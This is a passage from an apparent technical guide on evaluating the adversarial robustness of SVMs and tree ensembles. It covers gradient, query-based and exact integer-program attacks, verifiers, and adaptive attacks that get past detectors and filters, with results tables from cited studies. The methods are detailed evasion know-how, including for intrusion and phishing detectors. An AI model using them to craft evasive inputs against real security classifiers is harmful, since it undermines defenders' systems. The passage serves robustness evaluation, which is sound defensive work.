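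The simplest remedy is 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent kernel values down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸. With γ = 10, that covers distances up to about 8.4. Evaluators should check the precision at every stage, because attack software may convert inputs to 32 bits even if the SVM itself uses 64. They should also compute the gradient from the formula instead of from differences between scores, which can round to zero. For example, if b = −0.2, adding 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ gives exactly −0.2 even in 64-bit arithmetic.

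Attacking the margin f instead of a probability also helps. Platt scaling turns the margin into a probability p, whose gradient contains a factor p(1 − p) that the margin's gradient does not. With a slope of a = 5 and no offset, a margin of 4 gives 1 − p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic p then rounds to 1, and the factor becomes zero if the software computes 1 − p by subtraction.

Neither remedy guarantees that the gradient points in the right direction. Han and Rubinstein trained SVMs to separate 3s from 4s and tried to turn 3s into 4s within 30 steps. The success rate fell from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 53.4% at γ = 0.05 and 5.3% at γ = 0.5, while clean accuracy stayed between 99.5% and 99.8%. With a large γ, an input can move away from its own class and get stuck in the gap between the two classes.

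For more than two classes, they replaced the usual score with the ratio f₁/f₂ of the two highest class scores. This raised the attack's success from 24% to 100% on the ten-digit SVM. They warn that an attack using the difference f₁ − f₂ can stall just as the original attack does. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the ratio raised success only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the second score was always negative. The ratio doesn't help with two classes, where the scores are f and −f and the ratio is always −1.

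Starting from the other class works in both cases. In the example from the first section, with a positive point at 0, a negative one at 1 and γ = 100, the slope at 0 is about −7 × 10⁻⁴². An attacker who starts at 1 and repeatedly halves the interval can locate the boundary at 0.5 to within 0.001 in ten queries. The slope there is about −3 × 10⁻⁹, which is small but easy to compute and rescale. With many features, the attacker can search the line from the input to a training point of another class in the same way, then use gradients near the boundary to look for a boundary point closer to the input.

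### Proving that no attack can succeed

When every attack on an SVM fails, formal verification can sometimes prove that no adversarial example exists within the attack budget. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, take the box of all inputs within an L∞ budget and calculate a range that must contain the SVM's score for every input in the box. If the whole range is positive, no input in the box can receive the negative label.

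The simplest calculation replaces each feature with an interval and carries the intervals through the formula. The resulting range is often too wide because the calculation treats repeated uses of a feature as independent. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. Ranzato and Zanella therefore also use expressions that keep track of which feature each term came from. In their example, an SVM with four support vectors and two features, interval arithmetic puts the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't rule out a change of label because the score could be positive or negative. The second method puts the score between 0.20 and 3.07, so it is always positive and the label cannot change.

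They compared their results with DeepPoly's published results on the first 100 MNIST test images. DeepPoly is a neural network verifier. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust.

| L∞ budget | RBF-kernel SVM | SVM with polynomial kernel | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
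| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The results for the SVMs are strong, and verification took at most half a second per image. The comparison with the networks is less certain, because Ranzato and Zanella read the DeepPoly figures off charts and a verifier with loose bounds can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. The largest perturbation tested is also a tenth of the 0.3 common on MNIST. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) does the same kind of evaluation with a different method.

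Verification needs the support vectors and their weights, which the evaluator has even if the defence does not. It is most useful on the undefended model, where it bounds how much a defence can improve accuracy under attack. If an SVM provably labels 97% of all test inputs correctly under every allowed attack, no defence can raise that accuracy by more than 3 points at the same attack budget.

### A common attack that uses only labels

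Every family of classifier returns a label, so an attack that needs only labels can be used on all of them. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are two widely used examples. Both start with an input that the classifier labels differently from the original, such as a training example from another class, and then reduce its distance to the original.

Boundary Attack moves a misclassified point towards the original input by trial and error. It takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original roughly the same, then a small step towards the original. If the new point is still misclassified, the attack keeps it, and otherwise it tries again. Over thousands of queries, the point moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original.

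HopSkipJump uses its queries to estimate a direction:

1. It halves the line between the wrongly labelled point and the original until it reaches the boundary.
2. It adds B small random vectors u_b to the boundary point and queries each result. It sets φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original label. The average of φ_b u_b points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wrong class.
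3. It takes a step in that direction, then returns to the first stage.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of features. If the boundary is flat, the direction estimated from 100 queries has a cosine with the true direction of about 0.9 for 14 features but about 0.27 for 784. With the usual settings, the first round uses 100 random vectors and the number of vectors grows with the square root of the round number, so 5,000 queries are enough for about 17 rounds. A query budget that is ample for a small table may therefore be far too small for images, and a model can look robust because the attack ran out of queries.

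The query budget can also change which model looks more robust. Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran a refined version of Boundary Attack on several classifiers trained on the same ten classes of photographs. The SVMs were linear. Both the SVMs and the boosted trees used hand-designed image features (HOG or SIFT). The table shows how often the attack succeeded within each query budget.

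| Classifier | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 9% | 49% | 97% | 100% |
| SVM on HOG features | 21% | 43% | 99% | 100% |
| Boosted trees on HOG features | 14% | 24% | 64% | 87% |
| SVM on SIFT features | 6% | 19% | 75% | 95% |
| Boosted trees on SIFT features | 8% | 33% | 82% | 90% |

The network looks harder to fool than the SVM on HOG features at 500 queries, but easier at 1,000. With SIFT features, the trees are easier to fool than the SVM at 5,000 queries, but harder at 15,000. An evaluator should therefore report success rates at several query budgets and continue the attacks until the rates level off. Where possible, the attacks should also start from the same wrongly labelled examples for every model, since a lucky starting point saves many queries.

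*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library that includes both attacks. The library accepts scikit-learn models and pipelines, XGBoost, the main neural network libraries, and any Python function that returns predictions. A pipeline of PCA followed by an SVM therefore works as a single model. Gradient attacks also need the model to supply gradients through the library's interface, and a tree ensemble cannot supply useful ones.

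### Checking that the attacks work

*AttackBench* (2024), which compared gradient attacks under equal query limits, found implementation problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. A linear SVM is a good first test of an attack's implementation because its robustness radius can be calculated exactly. The radius is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ in the L2 norm and |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ in the L∞ norm. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 1, the radii are 0.2 and about 0.143. An attack that returns 0.3 has missed the smallest perturbation, and one that returns 0.1 must have a bug, because no perturbation that small can change the prediction.

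On the real models, robust accuracy should never rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, since every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, and it should reach zero at a large enough budget. For images with pixels from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. If an attack at this budget still leaves 40% of images correctly classified, it is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

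An evaluator can double the number of iterations to check that more steps make almost no difference to the final result. Because PGD with a fixed step may level off too early, this check should include other step sizes and new random starts. For SVMs, it also helps to count the inputs at which the gradient is exactly zero before the attack begins.

Gradient attacks should normally do better than query attacks because they use more information. If they do clearly worse, as on network B, the likely cause is gradient masking. A small gap is less worrying, because Square Attack, a query attack, was the strongest single attack on most of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, including network C, where it led by two points.

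*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises an influential 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues ask for diverse attacks, proof that they have converged, and attacks adapted to the defence. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could produce a poor evaluation. Publishing the attack code and the perturbed inputs along with the accuracies is therefore sensible, so that others can try to find smaller perturbations.

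## Attacking tree ensembles

In an example ensemble, two small trees test the same feature. One tree adds 1 to the score if the feature is below 0.50 and subtracts 2 otherwise. The other subtracts 1.5 if the feature is below 0.30 and adds 0.5 otherwise. An input with the value 0.42 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its label is positive.

An attacker might try to estimate the slope by querying the model at 0.4201. The score there is also 1.5, so the estimated slope is zero, and more queries of this kind give the same result. A random move of up to 0.15 in either direction lands above 0.50 about 23% of the time and below 0.30 another 10% of the time. The label is negative in both regions, so the probability that at least one of ten random tries will succeed is about 98%.

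### ZOO and Square Attack

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is a query attack that estimates slopes. For each feature j it computes

g_j = (L(x + h·e_j) − L(x)) / h,

where L is the loss, h is a small step and e_j is a vector that changes only feature j. It then moves the features in the direction that should raise the loss. On a tree ensemble, g_j is zero unless a split lies within h of the feature's current value.

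Square Attack uses random search instead. It moves a random block of features to the edge of the budget, queries the model and keeps the change if the loss rises. The block is a square of pixels in an image or a group of columns in a table. Because each move uses the full budget, the attack can cross splits that ZOO's small steps never reach.

Rajhans and Khawarev ran both attacks and HopSkipJump on random forests and XGBoost models for four security datasets. The datasets cover phishing addresses (10,000 records, 48 features), general network traffic (UNSW-NB15, 82,332 records, 43 features), traffic from connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT, 40,000 records, 10 features) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021, 20,000 records, 83 features). They tested ten L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

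They summarised the results with a robustness index, the average accuracy over that range of budgets:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

If the attack is exact, a correctly labelled input with robustness radius ρ contributes min(ρ, ε_max)/ε_max to the index, and a mislabelled input contributes zero. An index of 0.362 therefore means an average radius of about 0.11 standard deviations, with radii above 0.3 counted as 0.3. The index doesn't show at which budgets a model fails. A model that is right on half the inputs at every budget scores 0.5, and so does one that is right on every input up to a budget of 0.15 and wrong on every input beyond it.

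| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
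| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

XGBoost looks more robust than the forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but less robust on three of them under Square Attack, although the difference on NF-ToN-IoT is small enough to be due to chance. On the phishing data, XGBoost's ZOO index of 0.980 is almost equal to its clean accuracy.

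ZOO did not fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data it used 980 queries per input at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. Rajhans and Khawarev also varied the number of slopes ZOO estimated and the number of steps it took on that data. Estimating slopes for all the features instead of 12% of them left XGBoost's index unchanged at 0.970, and taking 200 steps instead of 20 left it unchanged at 0.920. The forest's index fell slightly in both experiments, from 0.957 to 0.926 with more slopes and from 0.843 to 0.820 with more steps. On UNSW-NB15, estimating more slopes lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, so some of the queries must have crossed splits.

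Neither experiment changed h, which determines whether a query can cross a split. In the two-tree example, h = 0.1 would move the query from 0.42 to 0.52 and reveal the drop in the score. Larger steps would be worth testing before concluding that ZOO cannot work on XGBoost.

Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that ZOO does better on forests because averaging smooths their boundaries, but a forest's score is just as flat inside each box. The number of splits may matter more, because a small step is more likely to cross a split when there are more of them. On the phishing data, the forest's trees were up to 12 levels deep, which allows up to 4,095 splits per tree, compared with 63 for XGBoost's six levels.

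### How far to trust these numbers

The table's results come from a single seed. ZOO and Square Attack ran on 300 inputs and HopSkipJump on 120, which gives standard errors of up to 0.03 and 0.05 respectively. The forest's phishing scores of 0.805 and 0.793 are therefore indistinguishable. The main finding is firmer, because Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison of ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five seeds. The average gap was 0.575 on the phishing data, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and at least 0.534 on the other datasets. Some other figures are less certain, such as the forest's score on UNSW-NB15 under ZOO, which is 0.806 in the main table but 0.949 in the discussion.

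The attacks also had unequal query budgets, all small compared with the 5,000 queries AutoAttack gives Square Attack, so the true scores could be well below those in the table. HopSkipJump estimated each direction from only 20 random vectors. Even on a flat boundary, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be about 0.77 with 10 features and 0.37 with 83. This may be why HopSkipJump came close to Square Attack on NF-ToN-IoT but was far behind it against XGBoost on HIKARI-2021.

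The study can't rank trees against neural networks, because it tested its network only against gradient attacks. In the main experiment, projected gradient descent took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 even when the budget was 0.3. It did less damage than a single full-sized gradient step.

Researchers still use ZOO to evaluate defences for trees. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) put a black-box defence around six intrusion detectors, including a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. They attacked the forest with ZOO and a neural network with a one-step gradient attack. Without the defence, ZOO reduced the forest's accuracy on CIC-IDS-2017 from 99.6% to 79.5%. ZOO evidently found some adversarial examples, but a random search might have found many more.

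Zaman and Shahzad did not attack XGBoost or LightGBM directly, arguing that these models' flat scores make gradient directions uninformative. That is correct, but the Square Attack results show that such a model can still be easy to fool. The study therefore leaves open how robust its tree models are without the defence, and so how much the defence adds.

### The exact attack as an integer program

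An evaluator with access to the trees can do better than random search. Kantchelian and colleagues expressed the search for the smallest label-changing perturbation as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. Such a program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

The program has a variable for every distinct split and every leaf. In the two-tree example, let p₁ be 1 if the altered feature is below 0.30 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ do the same for 0.50. Let a₁ and a₂ mark which leaf the input reaches in the tree that splits at 0.50, and b₁ and b₂ which leaf it reaches in the tree that splits at 0.30. The program is:

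- Minimise 0.12p₁ + 0.08(1 − p₂), the distance from 0.42.
- Require p₁ ≤ p₂, because a value below 0.30 is also below 0.50.
- Require a₁ = p₂, a₂ = 1 − p₂, b₁ = p₁ and b₂ = 1 − p₁, so that the leaves match the splits.
- Require a₁ − 2a₂ − 1.5b₁ + 0.5b₂ ≤ 0, so that the score is no longer positive.

Only three settings of p₁ and p₂ are consistent. A value between the splits keeps the score at 1.5, which breaks the last rule. A value below 0.30 gives a score of −0.5 at a distance of 0.12, and a value of 0.50 or more gives a score of −1.5 at a distance of 0.08. The robustness radius is the smaller distance, 0.08.

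Real ensembles produce the same kind of program, but with thousands of variables. Deeper trees need two constraints per split to link the leaves to the answers on their paths. For the L∞ norm, the program gains one variable that must be at least as large as the change to every feature, and the solver minimises that variable. Evaluators can also add constraints that keep records valid. If K columns encode a category such as card type, and p_i is 1 when column i is below 0.5, then Σp_i = K − 1 forces exactly one column to be 1. The solver then finds the smallest change that produces a valid category. Chen and colleagues point out that if the solver reports that no solution exists within the budget, there is no adversarial example there.

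Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding some input to which a tree ensemble gives a positive score is NP-complete, so a fast method for every ensemble would also solve a large class of problems believed to have no fast solution. Their proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of m clauses, such as "A or not B or C". For each clause, they build a tree that tests its three variables and outputs −m if the clause is false and 1 if it is true. The ensemble's score is the sum of these outputs, which is m if every clause is true and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

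This describes the worst case, and the solver did finish on the ordinary forest and boosted trees in the same study. On the boosted trees that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core machine. They reported the best perturbation found within an hour, so the figures for that model are upper bounds on its radii.

### One convex program per region

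Yang and colleagues reached exact answers by another route. Their region-based attack applies to any classifier that divides the input space into convex regions and gives the same label throughout each one. For every region P_i with a different label from x, it solves

min ‖x − z‖ over all z in P_i,

and keeps the closest answer. For trees the regions are boxes, so the nearest point is easy to find: each feature that lies outside the box's range moves to the edge, and the others stay put. The same attack is exact for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have one region per training point.

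The attack is fast on a single tree, which has only as many regions as leaves, but a forest has far too many regions for the same attack to be fast. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, counted the possible combinations of leaves in small XGBoost ensembles trained on housing data with eight features. With trees at most five levels deep, six trees had 62,248 combinations, seven had 173,826 and eight had 385,214. Most of the 10¹² combinations that eight trees could have in theory are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but the number of possible combinations still more than doubled with each extra tree.

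For forests, Yang and colleagues therefore used an approximate version that searches only the regions containing the training points closest to x from another class, up to 100 in their tests. They compared both versions with a query attack that uses only labels. The table gives the average L∞ distance to the adversarial example found, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Smaller values mean a stronger attack.

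| Dataset | Tree, query attack | Tree, exact | Forest, query attack | Forest, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.139 | 0.070 | 0.364 | 0.446 |
| Cancer | 0.334 | 0.255 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| Covtype | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.214 |
| Diabetes | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 or 6 | 0.134 | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.188 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 or 5 | 0.185 | 0.115 | 0.188 | 0.246 |
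| Fourclass | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| Halfmoon | 0.148 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.171 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

On the credit data, the query attack made the single tree look twice as robust as it is. Across the nine datasets, it overstated the average distance by 31% to 99%. These are single trees, and those for the image data use at most 25 features, so they should be fairly easy to attack with queries.

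On forests, the approximate attack found smaller perturbations on five datasets. Its perturbations were larger on the credit data, on diabetes and, by 31%, on one pair of Fashion-MNIST classes. The two attacks tied on MNIST. These tests don't establish how far either attack was from the true radii of the forests, so it makes sense to run both and keep the smaller perturbation for each input.

### Faster attacks on large ensembles

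Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, developed a search that moves between combinations of leaves. Their method, LT-Attack, works as follows:

1. Find a wrongly labelled input by adding random noise to x, and move it towards x until it is close to the boundary.
2. Look up the leaf that this input reaches in each tree.
3. List the possible combinations that differ in one tree's leaf, and calculate how close each one's box comes to x.
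4. Move to the closest box that still has the wrong label, and repeat until no such move brings the input closer.

The attack repeats this from 20 starting points and keeps the best result. Each round takes little computation because only the trees whose splits hold the input in its current position can offer an improvement. Changing one feature at a time would take even less, but that search gets stuck when reaching a better leaf requires changing two features together. On MNIST, its average L2 perturbation was 0.229, compared with 0.108 for LT-Attack.

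Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with the exact program, the approximate region-based attack, HopSkipJump and Cube. Cube is closely related to Square Attack. It moves a few random features to the edge of the L∞ budget and doesn't require them to be arranged as an image. The table gives average L∞ perturbations for ordinary boosted ensembles.

| Dataset | Exact | LT-Attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | Approximate region-based |
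|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.983 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.607 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.099 |

LT-Attack was the strongest of the fast attacks on every dataset tested. On MNIST it took 0.24 seconds per input, while the exact program took 375 seconds. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 10.5 million training rows, LT-Attack took 0.04 seconds per input, while the exact program took 52 minutes, or about 36 days for 1,000 inputs. LT-Attack did even better on random forests, where its perturbations were at most 17% larger than the exact program's.

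The approximate region-based attack did badly on large ensembles. On MNIST its perturbations were 70 times as large as the exact attack's, close to changing a pixel from black to white. With this many splits, the box around a training image is probably so small that its nearest edge is almost as far from x as the training image itself.

HopSkipJump is a natural choice for comparisons that use the same attack on every family of classifier, but it overstated the average distance by 39% on the small diabetes model and by a factor of about eight on MNIST. If its estimates are closer to the true distance on a neural network than on a large tree ensemble, the comparison will overstate the trees' robustness relative to the network's.

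### Verifiers

LT-Attack gives an upper bound on each radius, whereas a verifier, like the one for SVMs, gives a lower bound. The simplest verifier for trees finds the leaves that an input could reach within the budget and adds up the worst one from each tree. In the two-tree example with ε = 0.05, the feature stays between 0.37 and 0.47, so every reachable leaf is positive and the label cannot change. With ε = 0.15, the worst leaves are −2 and −1.5, for a total of −3.5. The feature cannot be above 0.50 and below 0.30 at once, so no input reaches both leaves, and the true minimum is −1.5.

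A verifier can tighten the bound by merging trees and discarding impossible combinations. On the MNIST ensemble in the table, one such verifier gave an average lower bound of 0.011, close to the exact 0.014, in 9.4 seconds per input. Its bound was much looser on a web-spam dataset, at 0.0002 compared with an exact 0.0008.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that builds combinations of leaves one leaf at a time instead of merging whole trees. It scores each partial combination by adding the leaves already chosen to the most extreme compatible leaf in every remaining tree, and always extends the most promising combination. If it runs out of time, it still returns a range for the most extreme score an attacker can reach.

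Evaluators attack the same ensemble thousands of times. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that the successful attacks mostly change the same few features. Their method searches those features first and runs the full search only if it finds nothing. On XGBoost, this made the exact program 1.6 to 5.5 times faster without missing any adversarial examples the full search could find. Skipping the full search was faster still, but missed adversarial examples on 6.4% of inputs on average, which would inflate robust accuracy by about as much.

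Even then, exact search can be too slow for forests. In the same study, the full exact search on 10,000 inputs took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours for XGBoost, but hit a six-hour limit for forests on six of ten datasets. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found that boosted trees are easier to verify, and that verification time grows exponentially with model size. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on MNIST, where the exact program took 21 seconds per input for a forest and 375 for the boosted ensemble. Evaluators should therefore time a few inputs on their own models before planning a full run.

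When the solver runs out of time on some inputs, an evaluation should report robust accuracy as a range. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly. Attacks fool it on 600 of these, the solver proves it robust on 310, and 40 remain undecided. Its robust accuracy is then between 31% and 35%. Counting the undecided inputs as robust would hide that the solver had stopped before deciding them.

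The proof also has to describe the model as it runs. XGBoost uses 32-bit arithmetic, so it stores a threshold of 0.3 as about 0.300000012. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) rounds every threshold and leaf value to 32-bit precision before passing its 100 trees to a solver. Kantchelian and colleagues instead leave a margin of 0.0001 at the splits. Whichever method an evaluator uses, a perturbed input that stops exactly at a split may return to its original side when the software rounds it.

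### Adding a defence

The exact program handles the trees but not every component a defence might add. If an autoencoder cleans the input first, for example, the protected system is no longer just a tree ensemble. Comparing exact results on the undefended trees with query-attack results on the defended system would overstate the defence's benefit, because the defended system would face the weaker attack. An evaluator therefore needs at least one attack that runs on both systems.

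The closest adversarial example is also a weak test of a defence, as Cao and Gong found with voting. Veritas can instead search within a given budget for the example that the ensemble misclassifies most confidently. Devos and colleagues tested detection on the closest examples and on two further sets, which allowed perturbations of two and five times the median closest distance. An evaluator can do the same for any defence, as long as the larger perturbations stay within the stated budget.

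### A recommended order

1. **Run the common attacks.** Use HopSkipJump on every family, and Square Attack or Cube where scores are available. Give them thousands of queries. ZOO is optional, and its results should never stand alone.
2. **Run LT-Attack** on the undefended ensemble, with about 20 starting points. For a single tree, use the exact region-based attack instead and skip the next two steps.
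3. **Run a verifier** on the inputs that no attack has fooled at the chosen budget, and set aside those it proves safe.
4. **Run the exact program** on the inputs that remain, with a time limit for each. For more than two classes, test the true class against each of the others.
5. **Check every adversarial example** on the deployed model, in its own arithmetic and against the rules for valid records. Then report how many inputs the attacks fooled, how many have a proof and how many are undecided.

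## Attacks that know the defence and attacks made on other models

A detector can catch nearly every attack made on the classifier alone and still offer almost no protection against attacks that account for the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a detector, a neural network trained to tell clean MNIST images from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of the adversarial images they made by attacking only the classifier. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 perturbation rose from 2.05 to 2.31.

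The attack on the bare classifier searched only for a wrong label and had no constraint to avoid images that the detector would reject. Such an attack gives an upper bound on the defended system's robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. A useful evaluation also needs an adaptive attack, which targets the model and the defence together.

### Querying the whole system

The simplest adaptive attack treats the model and its defence as one classifier. If q is a filter and f is the model, HopSkipJump or Square Attack queries f(q(x)) instead of f(x). If the defence is a detector, the attack succeeds only when the system accepts the altered input and gives it a wrong label. HopSkipJump must then start from an input that already meets both conditions, as a clean training example from another class usually does.

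This attack needs no knowledge of how the defence works, so it runs unchanged on a network, an SVM or a forest. Every evaluation should include it as a minimum. Random defences can disrupt it because the same query may get different answers. The evaluator can repeat each query and take the majority answer, though this takes many more queries.

### Steps that hide the gradient

A filter q that rounds its input has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the filtered classifier f(q(x)) has no useful gradient even if f does. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a workaround called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack makes its predictions with the real filter, but computes the gradient as if the filter were a similar smooth function. If the filter changes its input only a little, the attack can ignore it when computing the gradient and use the gradient of f at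 q(x).

An example is the earlier two-point SVM, with a positive point at (0, 0), a negative one at (1, 0) and γ = 1, behind a one-bit filter. The filter turns the input (0.40, 0.10) into (0, 0), where the SVM's gradient is about (−0.74, 0), so the attack increases the first feature. A step of 0.15 brings that feature to 0.55, which the filter rounds to 1, and the score drops from 0.63 to −0.63. The true gradient of the whole system is zero at the original input, so an attack using it would not have moved the input.

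BPDA doesn't help against a tree ensemble, because the trees' own gradient is zero too. The exact attack still works against a rounding filter, though. Rounding never reverses the order of two values, so a test on the rounded value is the same as a test on the original value with a different threshold. With a one-bit filter, testing whether the rounded pixel is below 0.3 is the same as testing whether the original pixel is below 0.5. The evaluator can therefore change every split threshold between 0 and 1 to 0.5 and run the exact attack on the altered trees. The result may show that the filter does improve robustness. For example, if a tree splits on a black background pixel at 0.02, the attacker has to change that pixel by 0.02 without the filter and by 0.5 with it.

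An autoencoder mixes features, so the evaluator cannot absorb it into the splits. A two-stage attack avoids the problem:

1. Use LT-Attack to find a point z that the trees label wrongly, and move it well inside its box.
2. Use gradient descent through the autoencoder G to minimise ‖G(x + δ) − z‖², keeping δ within the budget.

This needs only the autoencoder's gradient. The autoencoder may be unable to produce some choices of z, so it is worth trying many.

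### Defences that use randomness

If a defence adds noise or picks a random filter, the gradient from a single random draw may be misleading. Athalye and colleagues (2018) average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The evaluator should measure success on fresh draws, because an adversarial example may work only on the draws used to create it.

Noise can make an SVM or a tree ensemble easier to attack with gradients. For an RBF-kernel SVM, averaging the score over Gaussian noise gives the same kind of formula with a smaller γ:

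γ' = γ/(1 + 2γσ²).

In the earlier one-feature example with γ = 100, the slope of the plain SVM's score at 0 was far too small for an attack to use. Noise with σ = 0.25 reduces γ to 7.4, and the slope of the average score is about −0.0024. A voting defence counts labels instead of averaging scores, so an attack can use this slope only as a guide.

For trees, the average score over noise n has the gradient

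E[f(x + n)·n]/σ²,

which an attacker can estimate from queries alone. In the earlier two-tree example, with the input at 0.42 and splits at 0.30 and 0.50, noise with σ = 0.1 changes the slope from zero to −4.8, which points towards the nearer split. An evaluator who ran only gradient attacks could therefore conclude that noise had made the forest less robust, when it had only made the attack work.

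### Adding the detector's score to the loss

To get past a detector, an attack can minimise

−L(x + δ, y) + λD(x + δ),

where L is the classification loss, D is the detector's score and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the detector rejects the result. If it is too large, the label never changes. The evaluator should try several values.

The form of the loss also matters. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice often made a detector look much more robust than it was. For the detector described at the start of this section, they treated "reject" as an extra class, with the logit

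(Z_D + 1) · max_i Z_i,

where Z_i are the classifier's logits and Z_D is the detector's output, which is positive for suspicious images. Suppose the highest class logit is 4. If Z_D = 0.5, the extra logit is 6 and the system rejects the image. If Z_D = −0.5, it is 2 and the image gets its ordinary label. An ordinary targeted attack on this combined classifier has to achieve the wrong label and acceptance together.

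The same construction works for a two-class SVM with the scores f and −f, because the larger of the two is positive everywhere except on the boundary. With a narrow kernel, however, the gradient of f may be so small that the detector's gradient dominates their sum. Rescaling both gradients to the same length before adding them avoids this.

Tree ensembles allow a cleaner approach, because the label is constant inside each box. The evaluator finds a wrongly labelled box that overlaps the L∞ budget, then runs projected gradient descent to reduce the detector's score alone, clipping each step to the overlap so that the label stays wrong. Repeating this over many boxes improves the chance of finding an input that the detector accepts.

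### Aiming at an input the detector accepts

Some detectors have no useful gradient either. The attacker can then choose a clean input t that belongs to another class and that the system accepts, and make the altered input resemble t in whatever the detector measures. This approach is well suited to attacking detectors that compare inputs with the training data, as BAARD does.

The meaning of "resemble" depends on the family of classifier. On a network, the attack can match the hidden-layer values of t. On an SVM, it can match the kernel values between t and the stored points, which completely determine the score. On a forest, it can try to reach the same leaves as t in as many trees as possible.

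Adaptive attacks depend on the classifier as well as the defence, so the evaluator has to build and tune one separately for each family. Reusing the examples that defeated a defended network is not enough, because they may leave a forest's label unchanged even if other examples would fool the forest and evade its detector. Each family's attack should also get a similar amount of tuning, or the family with the least-tuned attack will seem to benefit most from the defence.

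### What adaptive attacks have done to published defences

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Against adaptive attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Results on MNIST were a poor guide to results on other datasets. To catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector network from the start of this section had to reject 40% of clean images.

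Carlini and Wagner also defeated MagNet later in 2017. Its designers had suggested choosing the autoencoders at random from a large collection, so that an attacker would not know which were in use. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, made examples that got past those, and found that the examples also got past MagNet. The perturbations were only slightly larger than those needed without the defence.

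By 2020 many designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these attacks were often not strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. No single strategy worked for every defence, so they had to find the weak point of each one and build a loss around it. They recommend keeping that loss as simple as possible.

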